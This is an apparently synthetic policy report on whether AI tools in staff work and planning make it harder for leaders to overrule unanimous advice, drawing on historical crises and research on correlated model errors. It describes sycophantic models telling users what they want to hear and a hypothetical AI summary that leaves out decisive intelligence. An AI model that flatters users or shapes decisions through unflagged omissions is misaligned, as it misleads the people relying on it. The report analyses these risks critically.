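# Do AI Strategic Advisers Make Leaders Less Able to Overrule Consensus Advice?

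## What does overruling advisers require, and where does AI enter?

Heads of government decide on war and other emergencies with advice from ministers, generals, intelligence chiefs and their staffs. Often the advisers disagree and the leader picks a side. Sometimes nearly all of them recommend the same course, and the leader must accept it or overrule them. Officials now use large language models, AI systems that read and write text, to summarise documents and draft briefings, and armed forces are building AI software that proposes plans. Whether this makes leaders less able to overrule consensus advice is an open question. No known study has tested it on leaders themselves, so the evidence is indirect and comes from past crises, experiments on officers and officials, and wargames (structured simulations of a conflict or crisis in which players make the decisions).

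In a hypothetical crisis, a president learns at two in the morning that a hostile neighbour has moved missile launchers up to the border. Five advisers arrive with a twelve-page briefing, and all five favour a strike on the launchers before dawn. The briefing sets out three options (strike now, strike tomorrow, do nothing) and ranks the immediate strike first. Junior staff wrote it in two hours with an AI system that condensed the intelligence, drafted the options and suggested the ranking. The raw intelligence included a report that the neighbour had scheduled a military exercise for this week, but the AI system's summary omitted it, and none of the five advisers has seen it. The president feels uneasy and has forty minutes to decide.

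### The terms

*Consensus advice* is a recommendation that all or nearly all of a leader's advisers support, which in this story is the strike. A leader *overrules* it by knowingly choosing an option contrary to it, so a president who misses the chance to act because a phone line fails has not overruled anyone. An *AI adviser* is any AI system whose output reaches the leader as analysis, options or a recommendation, directly or through staff. The president in this story therefore has one, despite never having typed a question.

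The ability to overrule consensus advice is worth having only because that advice is sometimes wrong. It is often right, and if the launchers really are about to fire, a president who waits may lose a city. Many such choices are *judgement calls*, where the evidence supports more than one defensible answer, so counting how often leaders overrule their advisers cannot by itself show whether they decide well.

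People can trust automated advice too much or too little. *Automation bias* means following it more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes it as over-reliance that persists even when contrary evidence is in view. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting automated advice that deserved to be followed. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), a former staff officer at the White House and the Pentagon, identifies both risks in government offices, citing distrust of valid machine outputs and surrender to automation bias under high stress. Knowing that a recommendation came from a machine is therefore not enough to predict whether a leader will over-rely on it or wrongly reject it.

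*Sycophancy* is a model's faulty tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, so its effect depends on who is asking. A sycophantic model will give the defence minister's staff a strong case for a strike if they ask for one, but it will also call the strike reckless if the president asks whether it is.

### What a leader needs in order to overrule

The president first needs to see an alternative concrete enough to order, such as moving aircraft out of range, calling the neighbour's chief of staff and reassessing at dawn. "Do nothing" on page nine is barely an option, since nobody has worked out what the forces would do meanwhile, what message would go to the neighbour, or what would trigger a change of course. A president who rejects the strike on those terms is giving up a finished plan without another to replace it.

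A reason to doubt the consensus is harder to come by. The advisers know more than the president does, and five of them agree. Good grounds for doubt might be a dissenting voice, a piece of evidence that does not fit, a memory of the same experts being wrong, or the discovery that five opinions rest on a *shared source*, meaning one model or document on which several seemingly independent advisers rely. The invented crisis contains two of these grounds, the exercise report and the shared briefing, and the president can see neither. (A leader can of course reject advice on a whim. That still counts as overruling, but it is no capacity that anyone would want to protect.)

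A leader who rejects unanimous advice bears sole responsibility for any disaster that follows, whereas the advisers would have shared the blame if the leader had followed it. Overruling them therefore requires a secure hold on office, allies who will defend the decision, and enough standing with the armed forces to survive their displeasure. AI could change this political risk by leaving a record. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) have argued, in a letter to President Trump, that the law already requires the White House to preserve its staff's official exchanges with chatbots. At an inquiry, such a log would hurt a president who had declined the strike when the system ranked it first, but would protect the same president if the system had flagged the exercise.

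The last requirement is time. Someone has to check the doubt and write up the alternative before the deadline. Faster staff work can give the leader more time, but it can also lead everyone to expect a decision sooner, in which case the leader gains nothing.

This report uses these four requirements to assess how AI affects a leader's ability to overrule advisers: a visible alternative, a reason to doubt the advice, the political means to bear the blame, and time. An AI system makes overruling harder where it removes one of them and easier where it supplies one, and the same system may do both. The list comes from reasoning about the leader's situation, and no experiment has established it. Some requirements are also stricter than others. A very secure leader can act on a weak reason for doubt, but no leader can choose an option that nobody has thought of.

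### Three places where AI enters

A leader can question a chatbot personally. President Trump reportedly asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, about Venezuela in December 2025, though The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence shows the chatbot determined the later US operation there. In this case the leader at least knows that the answer comes from a machine, and can press it, ask a second system, or ignore it. The weak point is the question, because a leader who already leans one way will tend to show it in the wording, and a sycophantic model will respond to that lean.

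Leaders see less of the AI tools that their staff use. Canter divides a staff officer's work into a requirement, an assignment, analysis, a deliverable (typically a paper, a course of action or a decision brief) and implementation. In this scheme, analysis includes framing the problem and breaking it into parts, so an AI system that helps at that stage influences what the options are about before any option exists. A section head then shortens the paper, a director signs it and a minister presents it to the leader. By then it carries the minister's authority, and the leader can't tell from the page which passages a model drafted unless someone has marked them.

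Omissions are harder to challenge than errors. The president can challenge a sentence in the briefing, but not the exercise report, because the briefing doesn't mention it. Each reviewer compared the draft with the previous draft, and hardly anyone went back to the raw intelligence. A junior analyst's automation bias can therefore reach the president looking like a department's considered view. In a roughly similar case in 2026, a flawed intelligence report prepared with AI help nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays CNN's anonymous sources. Distrusting AI does not protect a leader in this situation, because none of the advice visibly comes from AI.

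Human staff have always filtered what leaders see, but using a language model differs in two ways. A leader can ask a human drafter why something is missing from a briefing, but a drafter who relied on a model's summary may not know that anything is missing. Separate ministries may also use the same model, so that an omission in one briefing recurs in the others and looks like corroboration. Keeping a person formally in charge does not solve these problems. Kahn argues that merely placing a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, and the argument applies more strongly to a president who is several staff members removed from the machine.

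Planning systems are the remaining route. A *decision-support system* is software that gives a human decision-maker assessments or recommendations to accept or reject, and a planning system of this type generates courses of action and ranks them. The ranking depends on what the system scores. Suppose, in the invented crisis, that striking now has an 80% chance of destroying the launchers and a 40% chance of starting a war, while warning the neighbour and waiting a day has a 50% chance of removing the threat and a 15% chance of war. Scored on the threat alone, the strike wins, 0.80 to 0.50. Now subtract a penalty *w*, multiplied by the chance of war:

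- strike now: 0.80 − 0.40*w*
- warn and wait: 0.50 − 0.15*w*

The ranking reverses once *w* exceeds 1.2, meaning that the harm of a war is weighted slightly more than the benefit of removing the launchers. Almost any president would set *w* far higher. But someone else chose the scoring rule months earlier for a different purpose, and the briefing shows the president only the final ranking.

### What is in use in 2026

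*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a US memorandum of 9 January 2026, is the clearest official statement of intent. It sets out seven priority projects for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The project closest to strategic advice, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Secretary Pete Hegseth also told commanders that "speed wins", ordered officials to measure how quickly the projects complete their cycles of work, and warned that exercises without meaningful use of AI would face a budget review. These measures directly affect the fourth requirement, time, by pressing for shorter decisions. The published text contains no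 rule on marking AI-written staff work or recording dissent, though other military regulations may cover both.

GenAI.mil, another of the seven projects, gives the department's workforce access to commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini cleared by the department for sensitive but unclassified material. The department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026, which lets users get "a first, second and third opinion", according to *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez). By September, some 1.7 million of about three million personnel had used the platform and roughly half a million were using it nearly every day, according to a senior official's conference remarks reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). The official also said that frontier models would spread to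 the secret and top-secret networks. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher user count.

Neither number is much evidence about decisions on war. Most of the use is administrative, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, and Canter wrote in September 2026 that Pentagon staff officers still perform essentially the same duties as their predecessors in 1956. The figures do show that the people who would draft a crisis briefing now routinely use these tools.

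Evidence on military planning is thinner and comes from an interested party. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, stated under oath that a government version of Grok supports military planning workflows, report writing and "red-teaming" of adversary positions (probing a plan or assessment from an opponent's side). The administration used this statement, reported in *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026), to defend an xAI data centre in court, so it had a strong reason to present the model as indispensable.

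Intelligence agencies are moving the same way. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, who said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help analysts "draft key judgments", edit for clarity and check drafts against professional standards, while people would still do the thinking. It also quotes him on the agency's first AI-generated intelligence report. Ellis expects the coworkers to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Key judgments are the short conclusions at the start of an intelligence assessment and may be all that a busy leader reads, so drafting them is hard to keep separate from the thinking.

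The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that from January 2026 a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle* lists its tasks as supporting decision-making, analysing the councils' decisions in real time and giving technical advice. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes the membership in the present tense, so the appointment seems to have gone ahead. The announcement contains no example of the system's advice and no mention of crises or the use of force.

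Ministers know that this adviser is a machine, whereas the president in the invented crisis did not. But Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council* explains that the council also reviews policies and sends recommendations to the cabinet. The same system could therefore advise the cabinet twice, from its own seat and through the council's recommendation, and a minister might mistake this for two sources agreeing.

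### Three rival hypotheses

The pessimistic hypothesis is that AI makes consensus advice harder to overrule. Staff tools remove some of the alternatives and awkward evidence before the leader sees them, a machine ranking adds authority to what the advisers already think, and the record makes refusing their advice riskier. If this is right, leaders who receive AI-assisted briefings should see fewer distinct options and reject unanimous advice less often, including when it is bad.

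AI may also embolden leaders to overrule their advisers. A leader can ask a private chatbot for arguments at any hour without the embarrassment of admitting doubt to a general, and a sycophantic chatbot gives the arguments the leader hoped for. Leaders would then overrule their advisers more often without having better reasons.

On the hopeful view, AI widens a leader's options. It can quickly draft an alternative that advisers left out, test the favoured plan from the enemy's side, or find an exercise report that a tired analyst would have skipped. A leader with this help might still follow the consensus most of the time, so counting how often leaders overrule advice would miss the benefit. A better measure is whether they reject advice more often when it is wrong.

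It is also possible that AI makes little difference, because leaders overrule or defer for political reasons that no briefing alters. AI could also push leaders towards hawkish choices, which might be mistaken for making a consensus harder to overrule. The Jerusalem Post, reporting on wargames that a King's College London team ran with AI models, relays a warning that AI-generated options could nudge leaders towards harder lines. That would strengthen a consensus for a strike but weaken one for restraint, and a president whose five advisers all counselled patience might then overrule them. An experiment that gives its players only hawkish advice cannot separate a push towards hawkish choices from greater difficulty in overruling advisers. Researchers would have to vary what the advisers recommend as well as whether an AI system took part.

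## When have leaders overruled their advisers, and were they right?

The fullest record of a leader resisting advice comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, because President John F. Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings. On 16 October he learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach much of the United States. He consulted a group of cabinet members and other officials who became the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. Kennedy rejected his military chiefs' advice to bomb Cuba, and he argued for a trade of missiles that most of his civilian advisers opposed. The crisis ended on 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

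### The Joint Chiefs and the blockade

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services and their chairman, settled their position early on 19 October. They wanted a surprise air attack on a wide range of military targets, continued reconnaissance and a complete blockade, according to Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19*. The army, navy and air force chiefs also wanted to invade, while the chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, wanted only to prepare for it. (The typed notes read "Trade Cuba?" at this point, almost certainly a typist's misreading of "Invade Cuba?")

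Naftali and Zelikow's *The Presidential Recordings* (2001) contains the transcript of the Chiefs' forty-five minutes with the president. Taylor opened by summarizing their position, and Kennedy's reply was mostly about West Berlin, the Western enclave inside communist East Germany. He argued that attacking Cuba would give the Soviets an excuse to seize Berlin, and that he could then respond only with nuclear weapons. General Curtis LeMay of the air force disagreed. He thought the Soviets would push harder on Berlin if the United States did nothing in Cuba, and said a blockade would lead "right into war" and was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". Admiral George Anderson pointed out that a blockade would not remove the missiles already on the island and would give their crews time to make them ready. General David Shoup of the Marines asked why the country should attack over these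 missiles when it had lived with worse ones in Russia, but he too concluded that any attack would have to be a full one.

Anderson's objection was a good one, and Kennedy seems to have taken it seriously. Naftali and Zelikow judge that he left the meeting less sure of the blockade. Just before leaving on a campaign trip, he asked McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, to keep the air strike open as an option. History News Network has published a different reading, that Kennedy had come to tell the Chiefs about the blockade and not to consult them, but this is hard to reconcile with his request to Bundy.

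The civilians had split as well. Bundy had argued for doing nothing the night before, but after a sleepless night he wanted a strike. According to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), the former secretary of state Dean Acheson, the treasury secretary and the CIA director sided with him at the State Department that day. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara and the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, preferred a blockade. Secretary of State Dean Rusk then had two working groups write up the rival plans and criticise each other's, an early example of what political scientists later called multiple advocacy. They spent about two hours criticising the blockade plan and little more than half an hour on the strike plan. The criticism changed the options. In the morning Taylor had insisted that choosing a blockade meant giving up the strike.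 By evening McNamara was saying that a strike could follow if the blockade failed, which made the blockade much easier to choose.

On 20 October, Kennedy had to choose between an air strike and a blockade. Bundy, Taylor and the Chiefs backed the strike, and the treasury secretary and the CIA director backed it with small variations, according to JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962). McNamara supported the blockade, as did Rusk and Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations. McNamara warned that the 800 sorties planned would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best and kill several thousand Russians. Kennedy chose the blockade but ordered preparations for a strike within days. He also limited any strike to the missiles, although Taylor kept asking to hit the Soviet aircraft too. This was a sharp rebuff to the Chiefs, who four days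 earlier had preferred no action at all to so narrow an attack, according to Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*.

Kennedy rejected the united view of his generals, but he did not overrule consensus advice as this report defines it, because his cabinet members were divided and he sided with one group.

### The missiles in Turkey

On 27 October Kennedy came closer to facing a consensus. Khrushchev had written privately the day before, hinting that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. Now Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also demanded the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey, a NATO ally. Kennedy said at once that to most of the world this would look like "a very fair trade". His advisers disagreed, one after another, according to the transcripts in *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight,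 1987). Paul Nitze of the Pentagon said that the idea would be anathema to the Turks. Rusk wanted to keep Turkey out of the discussion. Bundy told the president that a trade would damage NATO and that this was "the universal assessment of everyone in the government" who worked on the alliance, though he added that they would all join in if Kennedy decided on it.

Kennedy's reasons appear most clearly in JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Seventh Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). The Jupiters were obsolete, and he had wanted them out of Turkey for more than a year. Refusing to trade them meant risking war in Cuba and Berlin to keep weapons of little military value, and few countries would support an attack on Cuba after such a refusal. Although Kennedy had been raising the Turkish missiles for a week, he now found that nobody had spoken to the Turkish government about them. Officials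 had reasonably feared a disastrous reaction in Ankara, but their silence left the president without a plan for carrying out the trade.

Kennedy was less alone than that morning's discussion suggests. The National Security Archive recounts that in the afternoon a Soviet missile brought down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba, killing its pilot, and pressure grew for an air strike or invasion. While Kennedy was out of the room, Vice President Lyndon Johnson asked McNamara why he would not simply trade the Jupiters if he was willing to give them up before attacking Cuba. Under Secretary of State George Ball, who had resisted a trade earlier, now doubted that it would wreck NATO. John McCone, the CIA director, said he would trade "these Turkish things" at once, while threatening to attack if the Soviets fired on another plane. When Kennedy returned, Ball, McCone and McNamara were apparently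 elsewhere drafting letters. Bundy asked Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, to explain the choices, and Thompson opposed any mention of Turkey. Kennedy therefore heard the case against the trade before he heard that several of his advisers had become more open to it.

Blight warns against reading the day as one dove against a room of hawks. Kennedy and his advisers mainly disagreed about which political cost was worse, the one at the United Nations if he refused the trade or the one inside NATO if he accepted it. (Bundy, one of the main opponents of the trade, transcribed the tapes himself, so a reader might want some distance from his account of the mood.)

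Kennedy avoided an open confrontation with his advisers. He publicly accepted the terms of Khrushchev's first letter and sent his brother to tell the Soviet ambassador privately that the Jupiter missiles would probably be removed in due course. Perhaps five members of ExComm knew. Robert Kennedy carried the message although he strongly opposed a trade, and the arrangement stayed secret for a quarter of a century, according to History News Network. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes the promise as hedged and finds that the documents don't establish what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had held out, so we don't know whether he would have overruled his advisers in public.

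### What made it possible, and was he right?

All four requirements from the previous section were in place for the blockade. By 20 October the alternative was a written plan with a draft speech attached. Kennedy also had political cover, since half his ministers agreed with him. He had much less cover on Turkey, so he relied on secrecy instead.

Kennedy's doubts came partly from experience. The Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had failed in 1961 after the Chiefs let the plan go forward. About two weeks before the missile crisis, troops had been slow to reach a riot at the University of Mississippi, and Kennedy had complained on tape that the military's promises of split-second timing never worked out. A better reason for doubt was that the Chiefs were experts on bombing, while the decision depended largely on how Moscow would respond in Berlin. LeMay's prediction that there would be no reprisal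 was a political forecast, on which an air force general had no special authority.

Having time to decide may have mattered most. Kennedy had four days before he had to choose, because the public did not yet know about the missiles and even the Chiefs preferred to wait until the 23rd to strike. In a television interview that December, he said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act in the first twenty-four hours.

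Later evidence favours Kennedy's choice. McNamara told the meeting on 20 October that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba. The true number was around 40,000, and they had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. LeMay was also wrong that the missiles would vanish into the woods. Naftali and Zelikow note that they were far too large. But Kennedy didn't know any of this, and he wrongly expected that even a blockade would bring Soviet reprisals, possibly a blockade of Berlin. He judged the risks better than the Chiefs did, and he was also lucky that his opponent backed down.

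### Stalin in 1941

Joseph Stalin had far more power to reject advice than Kennedy, and he used it disastrously. In the first half of 1941, Soviet agents in Berlin and Tokyo, commanders on the border and the British government all warned that Germany was about to attack. On 17 June the head of state security forwarded a report in which a source inside the German air ministry said that preparations for the attack were complete. Stalin scrawled an obscenity on it and called the source a disinformer. Around the same time, his defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, and the chief of the general staff, Georgy Zhukov, asked to bring the frontier troops to full readiness. Stalin refused because he feared provoking Hitler. He allowed a hedged alert only on the night of 21 June, a few hours before the invasion. The Soviet air force lost more than a thousand aircraft on the first day, many of them on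 the ground, and the Germans took some three million prisoners by the end of the year.

He had plausible grounds for doubt. Germany was still at war with Britain, so opening a second front looked irrational. Britain had an obvious interest in drawing the Soviet Union into the war. German deception offered an innocent explanation for the troop movements, and several of the dates named in earlier warnings had already passed without an attack. The previous section counted a source's past errors as a good reason for doubt, but here they helped to mislead him.

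Stalin's advisers also disagreed with each other. Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, passed on many of the warnings, but in March he told Stalin that talk of war that spring was probably British or even German disinformation. Golikov had good reason to slant his reports. Stalin had purged the officer corps in 1937 and 1938, and Golikov's predecessor had lost his post after delivering unwelcome assessments. Stalin therefore dismissed many good warnings, some of them softened by fear, but he did not reject a unanimous recommendation.

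Stalin met the four requirements for overruling advisers better than almost anyone. He had a simple alternative (keep the troops quiet), reasons for doubt, no one to answer to, and weeks to decide. Meeting these requirements allows a leader to overrule advisers but doesn't make the decision wise. Stalin needed an adviser who could safely tell him that his own theory of Hitler was the weak point.

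### The 2007 surge in Iraq

President George W. Bush's decision to send more troops to Iraq in January 2007 is harder to judge. Sectarian killing had risen steeply through 2006. General George Casey, the commander in Iraq, and General John Abizaid, his superior, wanted to hand the fighting over to Iraqi forces. The Joint Chiefs doubted that more brigades would help and feared that sending them would strain the army. The Iraq Study Group, a bipartisan panel, recommended that most American combat brigades leave by early 2008. Bush instead sent nearly 30,000 additional troops, most of them to areas in and around Baghdad, with orders to protect the population.

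Bush could do so partly because other people had prepared the alternative. His National Security Council staff had run their own review, and the retired general Jack Keane and the military historian Frederick Kagan had promoted a detailed plan from outside government. Bush also dealt with the politics by visiting the Chiefs at the Pentagon, promising them a larger army and Marine Corps, and replacing Casey with General David Petraeus, who believed in the new approach. Because Bush had support in the White House and among some officers, this too was not a case of a leader defying all his advisers.

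American military deaths fell from about 900 in 2007 to a little over 300 in 2008, and Iraqi civilian deaths also fell sharply. Bush's defenders regard this as vindication. His critics reply that Sunni tribes in Anbar province had begun turning against al-Qaeda before the extra troops arrived, that the Shia leader Muqtada al-Sadr declared a ceasefire in August 2007, and that sectarian killing had already emptied many of Baghdad's mixed neighbourhoods. In *Testing the Surge* (2012), Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro compared the timing of these changes district by district. They concluded that neither the extra troops nor the tribal revolt would have been enough without the other, so Bush deserves real but partial credit.

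The larger aim was a political settlement among Iraqis, but it did not last, and the Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014. The decision looks right if judged by the drop in violence by 2008, but the events of 2014 may make it look like a costly delay. The generals were also right to worry about the strain on the army, regardless of the outcome in Iraq.

### How far leaders depend on advisers

Three dramatic episodes cannot show what usually happens. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, gathered records of 2,685 meetings between US presidents and their foreign policy advisers from 1947 to 1988. They split the records into 104,504 contributions by 1,134 people and asked whether hawkish advisers, those more inclined to favour force, led to more aggressive decisions.

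Most of the participants could no longer answer a questionnaire, so the researchers estimated how hawkish each one was from their biography. They used Cold War surveys in which members of the American foreign policy elite had answered fifteen questions about the use of force, and fitted a statistical model to predict the answers from traits such as decade of birth, education, party, and military or diplomatic experience. They then applied the model to the people in the meetings, adjusting for the two parties' reversal of positions on foreign policy. This method avoids classifying someone as a hawk based on the same advice the study is trying to explain, but it gives people with similar careers similar scores even if their views differed sharply.

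The researchers found 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual (anything from a threat to the use of force) and 248 cooperative. They averaged the advisers' hawkishness scores in each meeting, giving more weight to those who spoke more. Moving from the most dovish average to the most hawkish more than tripled the expected number of conflictual decisions, though the difference between two ordinary meetings would be much smaller. The president's own hawkishness had no systematic effect, but eight presidents are too few to establish much.

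Jost and colleagues found evidence that hawkish advisers do not merely reflect the hawkish presidents who appoint them. Hawkishness varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them, and the pattern held when the researchers compared meetings under the same president. A president who already wanted a confrontation might still have invited the hawks that day, so the researchers also looked at the most senior advisers in office each month, regardless of who attended meetings. These advisers' hawkishness still predicted American involvement in military disputes. Because the study is observational, it cannot rule out the possibility that the presidents' own views explain the results.

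Presidents took an active part in these meetings. In a hand-coded sample, about a third of their contributions asked for information or advice, and 64% of the meetings contained some open disagreement. Hawkish advisers influenced decisions about as much under experienced presidents as under inexperienced ones, and their influence also appeared in crises.

This evidence shows that leaders depend heavily on whoever is talking to them, but not that they cannot refuse advice. In the data, a president persuaded by a good argument looks the same as one who gave way. The researchers leave open whether advisers change presidents' minds or supply views on matters where presidents had none. If advisers more often supply views, most advice takes effect before presidents have formed an opinion that could lead them to overrule it.

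### The decisions nobody remembers

People study Kennedy's choice because the stakes were enormous and it ended well, and Stalin's because it ended in catastrophe. The literature omits leaders who rejected unanimous advice on something minor, such as a naval patrol, and turned out to be slightly wrong. It also omits the many leaders who accepted a sound recommendation without incident. Memoirs make this worse because leaders have good reason to describe a successful decision as a lonely one. Kennedy's tapes are valuable partly because they show how much support he had.

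To learn how often overruling works, a researcher would need a list of every occasion on which advisers agreed, with the leader's choice and an independent judgement of whether the advice was sound. Jost and colleagues avoid part of the selection problem by coding ordinary decisions as well as famous ones, but they do not record whether the advisers were right.

A made-up example shows why the missing cases matter. Suppose three leaders each receive 100 unanimous recommendations, 80 of them sound, and that overruling an unsound one always leads to the right choice.

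| Leader | Sound advice overruled | Unsound advice overruled | Right choices out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrules ten at random | 8 | 2 | 74 |
| Overrules ten with good judgement | 2 | 8 | 86 |

The leader who overrules at random does worse than the one who never overrules, but still has two successes to point to. How strong a doubt should be before a leader acts on it depends on how reliable the advisers are, but being able to overrule them helps only a leader who can tell better than chance when they are wrong. An AI adviser that made all three leaders defer every time would improve the second leader's decisions and worsen the third's.

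## How could AI advice harden a consensus?

The most basic way AI could harden a consensus is by making one opinion look like several independent ones. Leaders trust five advisers who agree more than they trust one, usually with good reason, but the extra trust makes sense only if the advisers reached their views separately. In the hypothetical crisis, the five advisers who favour bombing the missile launchers all read the same briefing, for which an AI system had condensed the intelligence.

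### What five votes are worth

Suppose that each adviser is right about such questions 70% of the time, and that the president starts out thinking the strike as likely to be right as wrong. If the advisers judge independently, the chance that all five recommend a strike is 0.7⁵ (about 0.168) when a strike is right and 0.3⁵ (about 0.0024) when it is wrong. A president who hears five votes for a strike should then put the probability that the consensus is right at 98.6%:

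0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 0.986

If all five instead repeat one source that is right 70% of the time, they will agree even when that source is wrong. Four of the five votes add no information, so the probability that their shared recommendation is right is still 70%.

Most leaders cannot tell which of these situations they are in. Suppose the president thinks there is a 50% chance that the advisers share a source. Five independent advisers would all recommend the strike only about 9% of the time, whereas five with one source would do so half the time. Hearing them agree should therefore raise the president's estimate of that chance from 50% to about 85%. The consensus then has about a 74% chance of being right, which is lower than the 84% the president would get by averaging 70% and 98.6%.

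The president's own doubts should also count for more when the advisers share a source. Suppose the president is as good a judge as any adviser, has studied the question separately and thinks the strike is wrong. If five advisers independently favor the strike, the probability that it is right is still 97%. If all five are repeating one source, their advice counts as a single vote, and the probability is 50%.

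### The threshold for overruling

Whether 74% is high enough depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the consensus is right, *A* the cost of following a wrong consensus and *B* the cost of rejecting a right one. Following the advisers has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and overruling them has an expected cost of *pB*. Overruling is better when *pB* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*A*, which means when

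*p* < *A* / (*A* + *B*)

In the crisis, *A* is the harm from bombing launchers that were only there for an exercise, and *B* is the harm from waiting when they were about to fire. If *A* is nine times *B*, the threshold for striking is 90%. A president who takes the five advisers to be independent puts *p* at 98.6% and orders the strike. If they actually share a source, *p* is only 70% and the president should overrule them.

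| Chance of a shared source, judged before the advisers speak | Probability that the consensus is right | Better choice if *A* is nine times *B* |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | Follow |
| 5% | 92% | Follow |
| 10% | 87% | Overrule |
| 50% | 74% | Overrule |
| 100% | 70% | Overrule |

The choice flips at a suspicion of only about 7%. With other stakes it might not flip at all. If *A* is less than about 2.3 times *B*, the president should follow the advisers even when they share a source, and if *A* is more than about 69 times *B*, the president should overrule even five independent advisers. The accuracy of the source matters as well. A shared source that is right 95% of the time clears the 90% threshold on its own, so a leader could do well by following advisers who all rely on one very good model. The leader goes wrong by mistaking repetition for confirmation. (No real president knows any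 of these numbers, of course. The calculation is useful for showing how much depends on a fact that briefings seldom mention.)

Advisers relied on shared sources long before AI. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies relied mainly on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, for the claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. He had made it up. But he was a person with a file, so a sceptic who asked where the claim came from could eventually trace it to him. A shared AI model may be harder to trace, because drafters in five ministries could all consult it and then cite different documents without mentioning it.

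### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Giving each ministry a different model can keep AI advice from hardening a consensus only if the models make different mistakes. The remedy looks easy to adopt, and the Pentagon's platform already offers its users several models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and designs. Random choice is a low bar, though, because some wrong answers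 are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of votes. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. If *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them, the number of effectively independent votes is

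*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Kohli measured *φ* at 0.391, which makes nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise the total above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Agreement was still informative, because a single model was right only about 68% of the time.

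By the same formula, five advisers who each rely on a different model count as about two votes. Two votes at 70% accuracy give a probability of 84%, below the president's 90% threshold. This estimate is rough because the formula describes averages rather than unanimous votes, and Kohli's panel included models, such as GPT-4o, that newer ones have since replaced.

Human judges in the same study were less alike, with between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes across three sets of questions. But the comparison favors people because a human majority set the answer key, so any mistake that most people make counted as correct.

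Taking a vote among models does not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, though some of that is luck, since 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include a correct one. Even so, a leader who sees only the majority answer misses correct answers from the minority, whether or not they were lucky guesses.

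All these tests had right answers, but many crisis decisions are judgement calls. The best-known evidence on open-ended questions is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. On a scale where identical answers score 100%, answers from different models averaged between 71% and 82%. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

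*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, a September 2026 reply by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, weakens this evidence considerably. Any two answers to one question will share a topic and vocabulary, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence. The original study's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so we can't tell whether the models' answers are more uniform than those of a group of people.

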